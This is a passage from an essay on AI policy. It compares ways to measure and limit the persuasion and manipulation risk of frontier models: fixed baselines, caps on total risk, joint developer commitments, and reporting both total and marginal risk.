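The simplest way to stop the baseline from drifting is to hold it constant, as both companies have done for some weapons. In the example, the tenth company would then report that a world with its model is 10.5% riskier than the starting point. Human professionals are a convenient fixed baseline for persuasion because they don't become more persuasive every time a company releases a model. Hackenburg and colleagues have measured how much more persuasive models are than canvassers and debaters, so a developer could repeat the comparison for each new release.

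But a comparison with a fixed baseline ignores the harm that rival models would cause anyway. It measures how dangerous the technology has become rather than the effect of one developer's decision. A company that only matches its rivals would therefore report the same high risk as the company that got there first, even if withholding its model would prevent no harm.

#### A limit on the total

A regulator could instead limit the total. If it allowed the risk in the example to rise by no more than 10%, the first nine companies could release their models, which would take the total to 109.4. The tenth could not, even though its model would add no more than the others did. Companies would have an incentive to release before the allowance ran out. The regulator could avoid this by giving each company a share of the allowance, or by letting later companies release models if they paid for safeguards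 that reduced the risk elsewhere. Under a limit on the total, companies would also gain nothing by dividing a release into small steps.

Measuring the harm is the harder problem, because nobody has a figure for the total harm from manipulation and so nobody could say when it had risen by 10%. A limit on the models themselves might be easier to enforce. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed such limits in November, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

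A limit on perplexity would probably do little about persuasion, because a company could stay within it and still use post-training to make its models noticeably more persuasive. Post-training seems to have had this effect on GPT-4o. The company would need a separate limit on persuasion, as measured in experiments with people.

#### Joint commitments

If each company's restraint is useless only because the others carry on, they can solve the problem by acting together. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards is a step in this direction. One weakness is that it takes effect only if *every* competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, so a single careless company releases Anthropic from it. In the earlier example with a threshold at 50 units, six of the ten developers could have prevented the harm, so requiring all ten would have made the promise needlessly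 fragile.

The promise also depends on what competitors have already done. If every company adopted the same clause while none had strong safeguards, none would have to be the first to add them. Companies could avoid this if each promised to adopt certain safeguards on a set date, provided that, say, five others made the same promise.

Many people in the industry now want something like this for AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

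A much more modest agreement would be enough to address manipulation in part. Companies could share lists of the networks they have banned and apply the same checks to heavy users, so that a campaign banned by one company couldn't move to the next. This would directly lower the replacement rate, and each company's safeguards would prevent more harm. A banned campaign could still use an open-weight model, but that model might be less persuasive.

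#### Reporting both figures

A company can publish the total risk alongside its own marginal risk without anyone else's agreement. In the ten-company example, the last company would report that its model adds 1% and that the total is now 10.5% above the starting point. Anthropic has committed to something similar for catastrophic risks, at least when it relies on the comparison with competitors.

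Publishing the figures doesn't reduce the risk. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a company pausing. They also note that Anthropic largely judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. But regulators can't limit the total risk, and companies can't negotiate a limit, unless somebody estimates that total.

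For persuasion, independent researchers could produce both figures now. In the November 2025 benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures would be 18.7 percentage points in total and 3.1 points more than GPT-5, the next best model, though both measure persuasion rather than harm. Outsiders can also assess safety without ranking companies against each other. Emmerson and colleagues used 19 public tests to grade nine companies' models on a fixed scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Scores on harmful manipulation ranged from 26.7 for Mistral to 59.8 for Anthropic, and this was the lowest-scoring risk category for seven of the nine companies. The company that came first received a C+ on the fixed scale, but could report only its rank if it compared itself only with its rivals.
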